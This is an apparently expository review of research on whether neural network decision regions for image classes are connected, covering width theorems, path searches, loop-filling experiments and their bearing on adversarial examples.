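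A Klein bottle is a single connected piece, so edges and lines at every angle blend into one another. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* also reports a Klein bottle or a circle for larger patches, depending on the subset examined. But a patch of nine pixels is too small to show a cat or a dog, and even if patches blend smoothly into one another, the whole images they form may have no natural images between them.

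### Evidence from image generators

Image generators can turn a picture of one dog smoothly into a picture of another because of how they are designed, so the smoothness does not show that dog pictures form one piece. Many generators are continuous functions that turn a list of random numbers, a point in the latent space, into an image. The latent space is connected, and a continuous function turns a connected set into a connected set. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for the support of the generator's output. If real dog pictures came in two pieces, the generator would still produce a path between them, which would pass through images that belong to neither.

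Several papers treat the use of a single continuous generator as a defect when the data come in separate pieces. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proposes using several generators instead. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) proves an upper limit on the precision of a single continuous generator on such data, where precision is roughly the share of generated images that could be real ones.

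The images along the path between two dog photographs are better evidence than the fact that a path exists. If people accept every image as a photograph of a dog, the two photographs are in the same piece by the label-agreement definition. Even if people reject some of the images, the two photographs could still be in the same piece, because another path might avoid those images.

Brown and colleagues use the generators' limitation to test whether a dataset consists of separate pieces. If it does, one generator per piece should do better than one generator for everything. They used class labels as a guess at the pieces and gave both schemes the same computing budget. Because separate generators have more parameters in total, the researchers also trained a set of generators on randomly chosen groups as a control. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which compare the statistics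 of generated and real images; lower is better.

| Generators | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |

Splitting by class helped on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, random groups did best, and on CIFAR-100, splitting by class made results worse. Brown and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the small number of images per class. To support this, they write that generators do better on CIFAR-100 when they get the class label as an extra input, but the scores they report are worse with the label (206.0) than without it (145.0), since lower is better. Splitting CIFAR-100 into clusters that an algorithm found did help, with a score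 of 134.3.

Where splitting by class helped, the classes are probably well separated, but they could still be connected. A narrow bridge with very few images on it would be almost as hard for a single generator as a real gap. Datasets contain few faded photographs, so the route through plain grey that Guth and colleagues found may be such a bridge, which would make the two results compatible.

More importantly, the test compares classes with one another, but the limited-capacity argument is about pieces within a class. Contrary to Fan and Yezzi, Brown and colleagues conjecture that any handwritten 2 can change into any other 2 while remaining a 2, whereas a 2 changing into an 8 would pass through shapes that are neither. They also allow that some classes, such as 1 and 7, may share a piece. Comparing one generator trained on all dogs with separate generators for each breed would test Fan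 and Yezzi's premise more directly.

### Paths through real scenes

Photographs of a single object are easy to connect through intermediate images, because the object's pose, the lighting and the camera's position all change continuously. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) treats almost all labelled datasets as disconnected, except for video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical even when the class of action changes.

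If a class contains every natural image that shows a certain kind of object, most such classes are probably in one piece, because any photograph could be a frame of a film that connects it to other images in the class. For example, a camera can film a Chihuahua, turn until a Great Dane is also in view, and keep turning until the Chihuahua has left the frame. Every frame is a natural image that shows a dog. A film can connect a canoe to a container ship in the same way, without showing a vessel halfway between the two.

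Classes in many datasets are narrower. CIFAR-10 images typically show one main object, so images with two dogs would not count as part of the class, and a path between pictures of two different dogs would have to turn one dog into the other. Puppies and crossbreeds fill some of the gaps between breeds, but little fills the gap between a canoe and a container ship. A "ship" class limited to clear pictures of single vessels may well come in separate pieces. These pieces could still join if the threshold for label agreement is low, because both vessels shrink to the same few dark pixels as they recede towards the horizon.

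Fan and Yezzi's premise is therefore plausible if a class is defined strictly and probably false if it is defined loosely. For training a network, having images along a joining path in the training set may matter more than whether the path exists. A network trained on single-object photographs gets little information about images with two dogs, even if those images connect parts of the class.

### How close human boundaries lie

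The way people divide images into classes also has boundaries, and experiments can estimate how far these lie from photographs. Early studies tested whether people and networks label adversarial images the same way. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate a machine's labels, even for patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

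Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a more sensitive method. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like something the photograph didn't show, such as a cat. One version contained a change computed to make networks classify the image as a cat, and the other contained the mirror image of that change. With changes of 2 to 16 levels out of 255, people chose the first version a few percentage points more often than chance.

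This small shift in judgement does not amount to a change of label. Veerabadran and colleagues also tested changes of 32 levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, on cat and dog photographs. With unlimited viewing time, people chose the wrong animal 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a control in which the change was turned upside down. Human labels thus seem mostly stable under changes of the size that standard attacks use.

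Larger changes to an image can alter which category people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed photographs of animals by up to 30 in L2 norm, showed each for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among nine categories. Changes computed from an ordinary network had little effect, but those computed from an adversarially trained network made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

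Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. Human boundaries therefore often lie less than a quarter of that distance from a photograph, if one moves in the right direction. Random changes of size 30 don't affect people's answers, and neither does moving the same distance towards a photograph of the target category. A change of size 30 spread evenly over all the coordinates is about 20 levels out of 255 per coordinate, which is easy to see. Images moved across a human boundary are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people's own labels for them change.

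The experiment also suggests that human categories can touch. Gaziv and colleagues aimed some changes at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and often obtained images that people assigned to both. There may be no natural images between frogs and birds, but there are pixel arrays that people read as either. However, people had to choose among nine categories with no "none of these" option, so they had to assign every image to a category, as a network does. When the images were made from random noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time, although for some categories the images were often unconvincing.

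## What width and depth allow a network to separate

Fan and Yezzi assume that networks cannot easily produce regions in separate pieces. The regions a network can produce depend on its number of layers, the number of units in each layer (the layer's width) and the activation function the units apply to their weighted sums.

*Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz, 1991) showed that networks with a single hidden layer can form disconnected regions, contrary to an early view that they could form only connected ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the same group found, in work from 1989 onwards, that if the units switch abruptly between two values, the first layer needs more units than there are input coordinates to form disconnected regions. In 2018 Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar limit for networks of any depth with continuous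 activation functions.

### A theorem for narrow networks

The theorem has three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the input has coordinates, or more units than the layer before it.
- The weights of each hidden layer have full rank, which here means that no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the weights of other units in that layer.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and able to output every real number.

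Leaky ReLU meets the third condition. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor such as 0.1. Ordinary ReLU fails because it is flat for negative inputs, and S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid fail because their outputs are bounded.

If a network meets all three conditions, each of its decision regions is connected, regardless of the network's depth or how its weights were set. The proof works backwards from the output.

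1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. In the space of those outputs, one label beats another on one side of a flat surface. The points where it beats every other label are an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected.
2. Undo the activation function. Each output comes from exactly one input, which varies continuously with the output. This step stretches the set without tearing it, so the set stays connected.
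3. Undo the weighted sums. If the layer is as wide as the one before it, full rank makes this step reversible as well. If the layer is narrower, each of its points comes from a whole line, plane or larger flat set in the previous layer, and all these flat sets are parallel. Replacing every point of a connected set with such a flat set gives another connected set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until the input is reached.

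Step 3 fails if a layer is wider than the one before it. The earlier layer's outputs then fill only a thin sheet inside the wider layer's space, and later activations can bend the sheet. A flat cut through a bent sheet can cut off two ends that do not touch, as a straight line can cut both arms off a V.

For networks with a single hidden layer, Nguyen and colleagues drop the requirement that the activation can output every number, so the result also covers the sigmoid. The outputs of a bounded activation fill only a box, but the overlap of that box with an intersection of half-spaces is convex and therefore connected. In deeper networks, the box may overlap with a set that is connected but not convex, and that overlap can be disconnected. Nguyen and colleagues left this case open.

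### What happens when a condition fails

Nguyen and colleagues use small examples to show that the conditions cannot simply be dropped. One example is a network with two inputs, hidden layers of one and then two units, and two logits. No layer is wider than the input, but the second hidden layer is wider than the first. The activation function halves negative numbers.

The first hidden unit computes a, which is x₁ + x₂ if that sum is positive and half of it otherwise. The next two units apply the activation to a and to −a, and their outputs add up to |a|/2. The first logit is higher when this total exceeds 1, so when a is above 2 or below −2. Because the first unit halves negative sums, a falls below −2 only when x₁ + x₂ is below −4. The first label's region therefore consists of two half-planes, x₁ + x₂ > 2 and x₁ + x₂ < −4, with a strip of the other label between them. (The paper prints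 "and" between these inequalities, which no point could satisfy; its derivation gives "or".)

The bent classifier for two-pixel images is another kind of exception, because its weights can have low rank. One such network has two leaky ReLU units with a factor of 0.1, one receiving x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁. One unit's weights are −1 times the other's, so the weight matrix has rank 1. The units' outputs add up to 0.9 × |x₁ − x₂|, which exceeds 0.27 exactly when the two brightnesses differ by more than 0.3. The network therefore separates the two "unequal" triangles with only as many hidden units as inputs.

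Nguyen and colleagues built a similar network by hand for a blue class lying on both sides of a red one. When they trained a network on the same problem, its weights had full rank and its blue region was connected. They argue that training will hardly ever produce low-rank weights, because it is noisy and such weights are infinitely rare among all possible ones.

With ordinary ReLU, decision regions can be disconnected even if the widths and ranks meet the theorem's conditions. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, with two units in every layer, one label covers all points where max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) is below 1 and a separate wedge where x₂ is greater than 4 + 2 × max(x₁, 0).

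The limit on width is tight, because one unit more than the input dimension can be enough to produce disconnected regions. In the experiment with two inputs described earlier, trained networks did this with three leaky ReLU units.

### Connections outside the pixel range

The theorem concerns the whole input space, including points with negative brightness or brightness far above white. Pixel arrays occupy only a cube in that space, and a region connected in the whole space can be disconnected inside the cube.

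A small change to the two-pixel network shows how this happens. Changing the second unit's weights from (−1, 1) to (−0.99, 1.01) gives the weight matrix full rank, so by the theorem the "unequal" region must be connected. Its two sides do meet, but only where the brightnesses sum to more than 27, and the brightest possible image, the white corner, has a sum of 2. Inside the square, the edges of the "equal" band move by at most about 0.02, and the triangles remain separate.

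Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, make the same point with a ReLU network on a square, and note that the example is easy to adapt to leaky ReLU. The theorem therefore does not prove that even a narrow classifier connects the separate pieces of a decision region through actual images. Low-rank weights are rare, but they matter more than that suggests because weights close to low rank can also push the connection out of the pixel range.

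### The rotated digit

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such connections could explain adversarial examples. They took one handwritten 1 from MNIST and rotated it to make two classes. The red class contained rotations between −5° and 5°. The blue class contained rotations from −20° to −15° and from 15° to 20°, so the red class lay between its two parts. Each class had 2,000 training images.

A network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units, as many as the image has pixels, classified every training image correctly. Its weights had full rank, so its blue region had to be connected.

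To find a connection, they chose one blue image from each side and slightly altered a red image so that the network labelled it blue. They then followed straight lines from the first blue image to the altered red one and on to the second blue image, dividing each line into 10,000 steps. The network labelled the images along both lines blue with high confidence, though many looked like red ones. In a similar test on all ten MNIST digits, using a network with 200 hidden units, a path between two different-looking 5s passed through an altered 4.

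Nguyen and colleagues conclude that narrow networks create paths between regions that should be separate, and that an attacker could use these paths. They think a classifier has to be rich enough to represent the true boundaries, so at least one layer should be wider than the input. They reject the idea that a simpler classifier would be safer.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the theorem guarantees a connection somewhere, but not near the red images. Rotations of one digit form a curve in 784-dimensional space, and a region can easily go around it. The path passed close to red images because the researchers routed it through an adversarial example they had already made.

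A wider network would have been a useful control. Wide networks also have adversarial examples, and the same construction might well have worked on a network with 2,000 hidden units, for which the theorem requires no connection. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that an adversarial example can lie on a path between two parts of a class, but not that the need to connect those parts produced the example.

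### The width of real classifiers

Standard image classifiers are too wide for the theorem to apply, because a single layer wider than the input violates its first condition. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network for ImageNet, takes 150,528 numbers as input. Its first layer produces 64 grids of 112×112 values, or 802,816 units, which is 5.3 times the width of the input. The ratio is the same for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, whose first layer has 16,384 units for 3,072 inputs.

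Both networks also use ordinary ReLU and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The theorem does not cover networks with either feature. It therefore does not explain why these networks have adversarial examples, although their regions may still be connected for other reasons. Swaminathan and Akgün similarly note that such results show that architecture can constrain a region's topology, but do not settle whether the classifiers they tested have simply connected regions.

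### Regions without islands

Narrow ReLU networks face a different restriction. Beise and colleagues prove that if no layer is wider than the input, every component of every decision region is unbounded, so it extends infinitely far in some direction. The result holds for ReLU and for any continuous, strictly monotonic activation. It does not require the weight matrices to have full rank, and later layers may widen again within that limit. A region may still have several components, like the two half-planes in the example above.

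This is because enclosing a point takes many flat surfaces. In a plane, it takes at least three lines, which form a triangle. In d dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 surfaces, more than any layer of a narrow network has. With ReLU, a region can also be unbounded for a simpler reason. If a unit's input is negative, making it more negative changes nothing later in the network, so one can keep moving in that direction forever without changing the label.

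Adding layers does not remove the restriction. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) proves that deep, narrow networks cannot approximate a function whose contours are closed, like those around a hill. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (Beise and Dias Da Cruz, 2020) proves that on any bounded set of inputs, a network of this width with a single output takes its highest and lowest values on the set's edge. Such a network therefore cannot compute the robust function that Bubeck and Sellke constructed, which places a separate bump around each training image.

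Beise and colleagues tested the limit by training ReLU networks to separate a sphere from a larger one around it. They used inputs of dimension d = 2, 3, 8 and 20, and networks with 1, 2 and 10 layers and widths of d and d + 1. They trained each of the 24 combinations 100 times. No network of width d classified all the test points correctly. Some networks of width d + 1 did, although certain combinations in 8 and 20 dimensions never succeeded.

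The limit had no visible effect on real images. Beise and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten letters, and reached 100% training accuracy with layers much narrower than the input. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 that also had layers far narrower than the input, and these fitted nearly all their training images. Evidently none of these datasets requires a network to enclose one class inside another in every direction of image space. Beise and colleagues ask whether the relevant threshold might be the data's intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels, but they don't answer the question.

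The restriction is also weak inside the pixel cube. An unbounded component must leave the cube, so it must contain an array on the cube's surface, meaning one with at least one coordinate at its minimum or maximum. MNIST digits are on the surface because their backgrounds are black, and so is any photograph with at least one fully saturated value. Inside the cube, a component could be only a small patch around such an image and still extend to infinity outside it.

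A little more width, or a skip connection, allows a network to form bounded decision regions. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) proves that a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of d + 1 units can have at most one bounded component per decision region, apart from exceptional choices of weights and threshold. The theorem does not cover skip connections. In *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, Lin and Jegelka (2018) trained networks to separate a disc from a ring around it. Fully connected networks with two units per layer failed at every depth they tried, while networks with skip connections and one unit per hidden layer enclosed the disc once they had two hidden layers. The comparison somewhat favors the networks with skip connections, because those connections also carry the two input coordinates forward. As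 Lin and Jegelka acknowledge, one could count such a network as having width d + 1, though with far fewer connections.

### Depth and the number of pieces

Depth affects how many pieces and holes a region can have. *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (Bianchini and Scarselli, 2014) measures a region's complexity by the sum of its Betti numbers, which count these pieces and holes. For networks with one hidden layer and certain activations, Bianchini and Scarselli prove that this sum grows at most polynomially with the number of hidden units. In deep networks it can grow exponentially.

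Their examples of exponential growth use only two hidden units per layer, so even a narrow network's decision regions can have a great many components. If such a network has two or more inputs and a strictly increasing activation, however, all of those components are unbounded, by Beise and colleagues' theorem.

For images, the polynomial limit on shallow networks is too loose to be useful, because the number of inputs appears in the exponent. With n inputs, h hidden units and the arctangent as activation, the limit is proportional to (n + h)^(n+2). For CIFAR-10 and 1,000 hidden units, this is a number with about 11,000 digits, so the limit allows more pieces than there are possible images of that size.

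The difference between deep and shallow networks is easier to see with two inputs. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, build deep networks that fold the input space like paper:

1. The first layer folds the square in half in both directions and stretches the result back to full size. Four points of the original square now land on each point of the folded one. With two inputs, this takes four ReLU units.
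2. Each further layer folds again. After ten layers and 40 units, the original square consists of 1,024 × 1,024 small squares that all land on the same one.
3. A last hidden layer with five units marks out part of a ring in one corner. Unfolding copies the mark into every small square, and the copies in four neighbouring squares join into a complete ring.

This network has 45 hidden units, and the region it assigns to one label consists of more than 260,000 separate rings. If the 45 units were ReLUs in a single hidden layer, that region could have at most 1,036 separate pieces, because 45 lines divide a plane into at most 1,036 parts and the network's score is linear on each part.

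Ergen and Grillo also prove that two sufficiently wide hidden layers can produce a decision region whose Betti numbers exceed any chosen values. Unlike exact low rank, their constructions persist under small changes to the weights. The same method can give all labels in a multi-class problem complicated regions simultaneously.

These results contradict part of Fan and Yezzi's argument, that networks cannot easily slice space and glue the pieces together, because folding is a way of doing this. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) gives another small example of gluing, though it concerns a network's outputs instead of its decision regions. A ReLU network with two inputs, eight hidden units and three outputs can map the whole edge of a flat patch to one point, which closes the patch into a surface with the Betti numbers of a sphere. Networks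 can therefore represent gluing with few units. Fan and Yezzi's argument could still hold if training rarely finds such weights.

A fixed architecture limits how complex the topology of a network's decision regions can be, whatever the weights. *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (Gharesifard, 2026) proves this for a family of smooth activations that includes the S-shaped logistic sigmoid and tanh, as well as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU. But for a tanh network with two inputs and three hidden units, the limit is about 550 billion times a constant that depends on the domain. Gharesifard explains that the limit has to hold for every choice of weights and does not describe typical trained networks.

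Researchers disagree about whether a region's topology needs to match that of the class. Ergen and Grillo argue that it does, because a network that cannot produce the right Betti numbers must misclassify some points. Beshkov points out that two classes can each have a complicated shape and still be easy to separate. For example, two doughnuts lying side by side each have a hole, but a flat surface can separate them into two regions without holes.

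The two positions are compatible because the misclassified points need not occur in the data. If each class is a doughnut, the flat surface assigns the doughnut's hole to that class, which is an error only if something else belongs there. Likewise, a network needs a disconnected "dog" region only if images of other things block every path between two groups of dog images. Natural images are thin in image space, so they may leave many paths open.

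Researchers in this field choose the weights in their constructions by hand. Ergen and Grillo propose studying the distribution of Betti numbers over all possible weights in future work, but even that would not show which weights training produces. To find out how many pieces a trained classifier's regions have, researchers need to examine the classifier itself.

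## Whether trained networks have connected regions

The earliest account of where adversarial examples lie suggested that a network's decision regions are broken into many disconnected pieces. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They also suggested that these examples are extremely rare yet dense, like the rational numbers on the number line, so that one lies near almost every test image.

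A network's logits vary continuously, so if one label has the highest logit at an image, it also has the highest logit everywhere within some small distance of that image. An adversarial example can therefore be very close to a photograph, but not arbitrarily close. The comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally true, because every interval on the number line, however short, contains a rational number. Continuity also means that every adversarial example inside a decision region has a small ball of arrays around it with the same wrong label.

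Adversarial examples can also be hard to hit at random even if they don't lie in pockets. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 photograph is a flat surface at an L2 distance of 0.2. A step in a random direction spreads its length over 3,072 dimensions, so typically only about 1/55 of it points directly toward or away from the boundary. A random step therefore has to be about 11 long to cross the boundary, even though the network mislabels everything on the far side.

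Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation of this kind, based on networks behaving almost linearly. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* lists as a myth the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. It describes altering a photograph of a car along an adversarial direction and its opposite, by up to ten times the size of the original perturbation. The logits kept changing linearly far from the data, which would be unexpected if the wrong label covered only a small pocket. But a line through one photograph does not show whether the wrongly labelled area is connected to the rest of the region with that label.

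### Searching for paths

Fawzi and colleagues tested this by looking for paths between images with the same predicted label. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between the two images, which looks like a double exposure.
2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, find the smallest change that restores the original label and move the midpoint there.
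3. Join the midpoint to both images with straight segments, and check the labels at closely spaced points along them.
4. If every label is right, stop. Otherwise, repeat the whole procedure on each segment.

They ran the search on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and found similar results for three other networks. One end of each path was a photograph from the validation set. The other end was a second photograph with the same predicted label, a photograph from another class altered adversarially to get that label, or random noise altered in the same way. They tried 1,000 pairs of each type.

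The results suggest that a path always exists. The paths had about ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. However, the regions are not convex. A random blend of two images from the same region had about an 80% chance of staying in it, and blends of more images had a much lower chance.

The adversarial pairs are evidence that the altered photographs do not lie in small patches cut off from the rest of their region. If they did, no path within the region would connect them to ordinary photographs with the same label.

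The length of the paths also limits how far they can bend. A path that is 0.01% longer than the straight line deviates from it by at most about 0.7% of the distance between its ends. For two ImageNet photographs at Gaziv and colleagues' typical distance of 130, the maximum deviation is about 0.9. A deviation of that size, spread evenly over all coordinates, changes each by about 0.6 brightness levels out of 255, which nobody would notice.

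Moving the midpoint back into the region is a targeted adversarial attack, so the paths may exist partly because networks are fragile. If almost every image is an invisibly small change away from a region, a search can nearly always push a stray point back into it. Fragility would then help explain the connections, whereas Fan and Yezzi argue that connections between separate pieces cause the fragility. Fawzi and colleagues used networks with ordinary training, so one could test this by running the search on adversarially trained networks, where restoring the label should take larger changes.

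The paths between photographs also tend to stay far from other photographs. If three photographs are all 130 apart, the line between two of them comes no closer than 113 to the third. A change of 8/255 per coordinate moves the third photograph about 12, which is too little to reach the line, so most of these paths are not the harmful bridges that Fan and Yezzi's explanation requires. The region around a path could still be wide enough to reach other photographs, or it could have other bridges that do.

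### What a path search can miss

The algorithm checks labels only at sampled points. Fawzi and colleagues spaced these at about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images, and they acknowledge that the label could still change between neighbouring points. A Lipschitz constant could rule this out wherever the largest logit exceeds the others by a wide enough margin. But after the smallest possible correction, a midpoint lies almost exactly on the boundary, so its margin is nearly zero.

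The paths also leave the set of natural images, since few photographs look like double exposures. The search therefore concerns a region in the whole of image space, and the natural images within that region could still form separate pieces. Paths between photographs stay within or very close to the permitted pixel range, because every coordinate on a straight line between two photographs lies between two permitted values and the corrections are tiny. This makes them unlike the connections that narrow networks can make far outside the pixel cube. The noise images may fall outside the cube, because Fawzi and colleagues drew them from a sphere.

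The sample could also have missed small components. If all 1,000 searches succeed, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such pairs lack a path, so the searches would probably have detected a second component containing a few per cent of the images in a typical region. But ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so the sample includes only about one pair per label and is weak evidence about any particular label. It provides no evidence about components that contain neither photographs nor the kinds of altered image that Fawzi and colleagues used.

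### Paths with high confidence

A path can keep the same label while the network's confidence drops sharply. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition by looking for paths along which the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.001. The loss for a given label is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the label's probability stays above 99.9% along the whole path.

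Vrabel and colleagues started with pairs of photographs that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled with a loss of around 0.0001 or lower. They found the point on the straight line between the photographs where the loss was highest, and adjusted it to lower the loss, allowing only changes at right angles to the line. The adjusted point looked nearly identical to the original, and the path through it met the condition. They note that this adjustment resembles the way attackers find adversarial examples.

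The method also worked for unusual pairs. They connected a photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver that they had altered so that the network labelled it "golf ball". They also connected two synthetic "golf ball" images, one vaguely like a golf ball and the other a meaningless fine pattern. They found a path for every example they tried, but showed full paths only for selected examples, not for a large random sample.

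The altered revolver needed more than one adjustment, because the first left further peaks in the loss on both halves of the path. To see whether this was typical, Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example. For each pair, they measured how far the loss along the straight line between the two images rose above its value at the end with the higher loss. The median rise was 0.47 for two photographs, which divides the label's probability by about 1.6, and 5.30 for a photograph and an adversarial example, which divides it by about 200.

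Fawzi and colleagues also found nearly straight paths for adversarial examples, but they required only that the network give the right label along the path. The two results are compatible if adversarial examples are in the same component as photographs but confidence drops in between. Connectedness does not capture this drop. Vrabel and colleagues used it to build a detector of adversarial examples, which uses the loss along the line from a test image to a reference photograph of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was 93.7% for a strong attack that aims for a specific wrong label, but only 69.8% for the fast gradient sign method.

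### Whether many dimensions guarantee connection

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that connected decision regions are a general effect of high dimension and occur even in untrained networks. Their argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a grid join up.

Image space can be divided into cubic cells so small that the network's output barely changes inside each one. Suppose each cell has a given output with probability p, independently of the others. In a two-dimensional grid, the cells with that output form one dominant cluster only if p is above about 0.59. In d dimensions each cell has many more neighbours, and the threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/d.

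Let P be the probability that a cell with the right output belongs to the dominant cluster. It is left out only if none of its neighbours connects it to the cluster, which Vrabel and colleagues approximate as

1 − P = (1 − pP)^d.

When pd is large, 1 − P is about e^(−pd). For 3,072 dimensions and p = 0.1, this is about 10^−133, so almost every cell belongs to the cluster.

Even if the assumptions hold, the region may have more than one component. Dividing each coordinate into just ten intervals gives 10^3,072 cubes, of which about 10^2,938 would have the right output but lie outside the dominant cluster. The region would have one huge component and an enormous number of tiny ones, much like the pockets Szegedy and colleagues described. A search that starts from random points would almost never find one of the tiny components.

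The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, and Vrabel and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic. Neighbouring cubes nearly always have similar outputs because the cubes are small. They expect this correlation to make connections more likely, but it can also keep pieces apart. For example, a classifier might receive 3,072 coordinates but use only two of them, labelling an image "unequal" if they differ by more than 0.3. Neighbouring cubes would then almost always have the same label, yet the "unequal" region would have two separate pieces, however many other coordinates there were.

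This counterexample is a function chosen by hand, while the conjecture concerns networks with random weights. Vrabel and colleagues tested an untrained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Starting from noise, they optimised two inputs until each had a loss below 0.0005 for the same label, then connected them by a path of four straight segments along which the loss stayed below 0.001. They could not repeat this with an untrained GoogLeNet because the optimisation did not produce suitable endpoints.

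High dimension does not rule out holes either, so finding a path between every pair of images would not settle a region's topology.

### Filling loops

Swaminathan and Akgün looked for holes by trying to fill loops with surfaces that stay inside the region:

1. Choose four images with the same predicted label and join them in a ring, using Fawzi and colleagues' path search. The ring then stays fixed.
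2. Stretch a four-sided patch across the ring by blending the four images.
3. Check the labels on a grid of points in the patch, and accept the patch if they are all right.
4. Otherwise, cut the patch into four. If a new corner inside the ring has the wrong label, move it back into the region with a small targeted change.
5. Repeat this for each smaller patch, up to 14 levels of cutting. Once a patch is small enough, accept it if its four corners have the right label, without checking inside.

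"Small enough" means that the root-mean-square difference between any two corners, taken over all coordinates, is at most half a brightness level. If any patch reaches the last level without meeting either acceptance condition, the loop counts as unfilled.

They tested 1,000 loops, one per predicted label, on each of six ImageNet classifiers and filled all 6,000. None needed more than ten levels of cutting, though the amount of work varied widely between networks.

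| Network | Loops filled | Filled without any cutting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they subtracted each logit's average over the test images. They filled all 2,000 loops for the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 for the adjusted untrained ones. On average, the first patch had the right label at 82% of the sampled points in the trained networks and at 7% in the untrained ones.

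An unfilled loop does not prove that there is a hole, because the procedure may have missed a filling. The adjustment also changes the classifier, so training may not account for the whole difference. But both sets of networks have 3,072 inputs, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain why loops in trained networks are so easy to fill. Paths were easier to find than fillings, since even the unfilled loops had four complete sides connecting the images at their corners.

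### How large a hole the method can miss

To check that the procedure fails when it should, Swaminathan and Akgün applied it to an artificial region with a known hole. The region is a flat ring in two coordinates and extends without limit in the other 3,070. The procedure left a loop around the hole unfilled when the hole's radius was 0.5 brightness levels or more, on the same averaged scale as the threshold. When the radius was 0.25 or less, it missed the hole and wrongly accepted the loop as filled.

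These radii look small because they are averages over all coordinates. A distance of 0.25 equals a change of about 14 brightness levels in just one of the 3,072 coordinates. The exact limit applies only to this artificial region, but real classifiers could also have holes that the method would miss.

The threshold is also fairly coarse for ImageNet. An average change of half a brightness level across an image's 150,528 coordinates is an L2 distance of about 0.76, close to the limit of 0.9 on detours in a typical path from Fawzi and colleagues. Labels can change over such distances. When Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two finished surfaces at 8,450 points, they found six with the wrong label, all inside patches that the procedure had accepted because they were small enough. These surfaces were therefore not entirely inside the region, although further repairs might fix them.

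For 112 loops that the procedure filled at every threshold tested, lowering the threshold from 1 brightness level to 0.125 multiplied the mean number of patches per surface by 36. With patches one-eighth as wide, the number would rise by a factor of about 8 if wrong labels appeared only along a few curves in the surface, and by a factor of 64 if they appeared all over it. The factor of 36 suggests that in the harder cases, much of the surface fails the label check at every scale and is accepted only when its patches are small enough to skip the check.

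The perfect score therefore makes large holes around the tested loops unlikely, but it provides little evidence about holes smaller than the threshold. At the other thresholds, 13 of 588 attempts also failed because the procedure could not repair a point.

### Slices that look broken

Pictures of decision regions can make them look disconnected. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took three training images at a time and coloured the plane through them by the label the network gives each point. Their fragmentation score is the number of connected single-label pieces in the part of the plane around the three images, averaged over 1,000 triplets.

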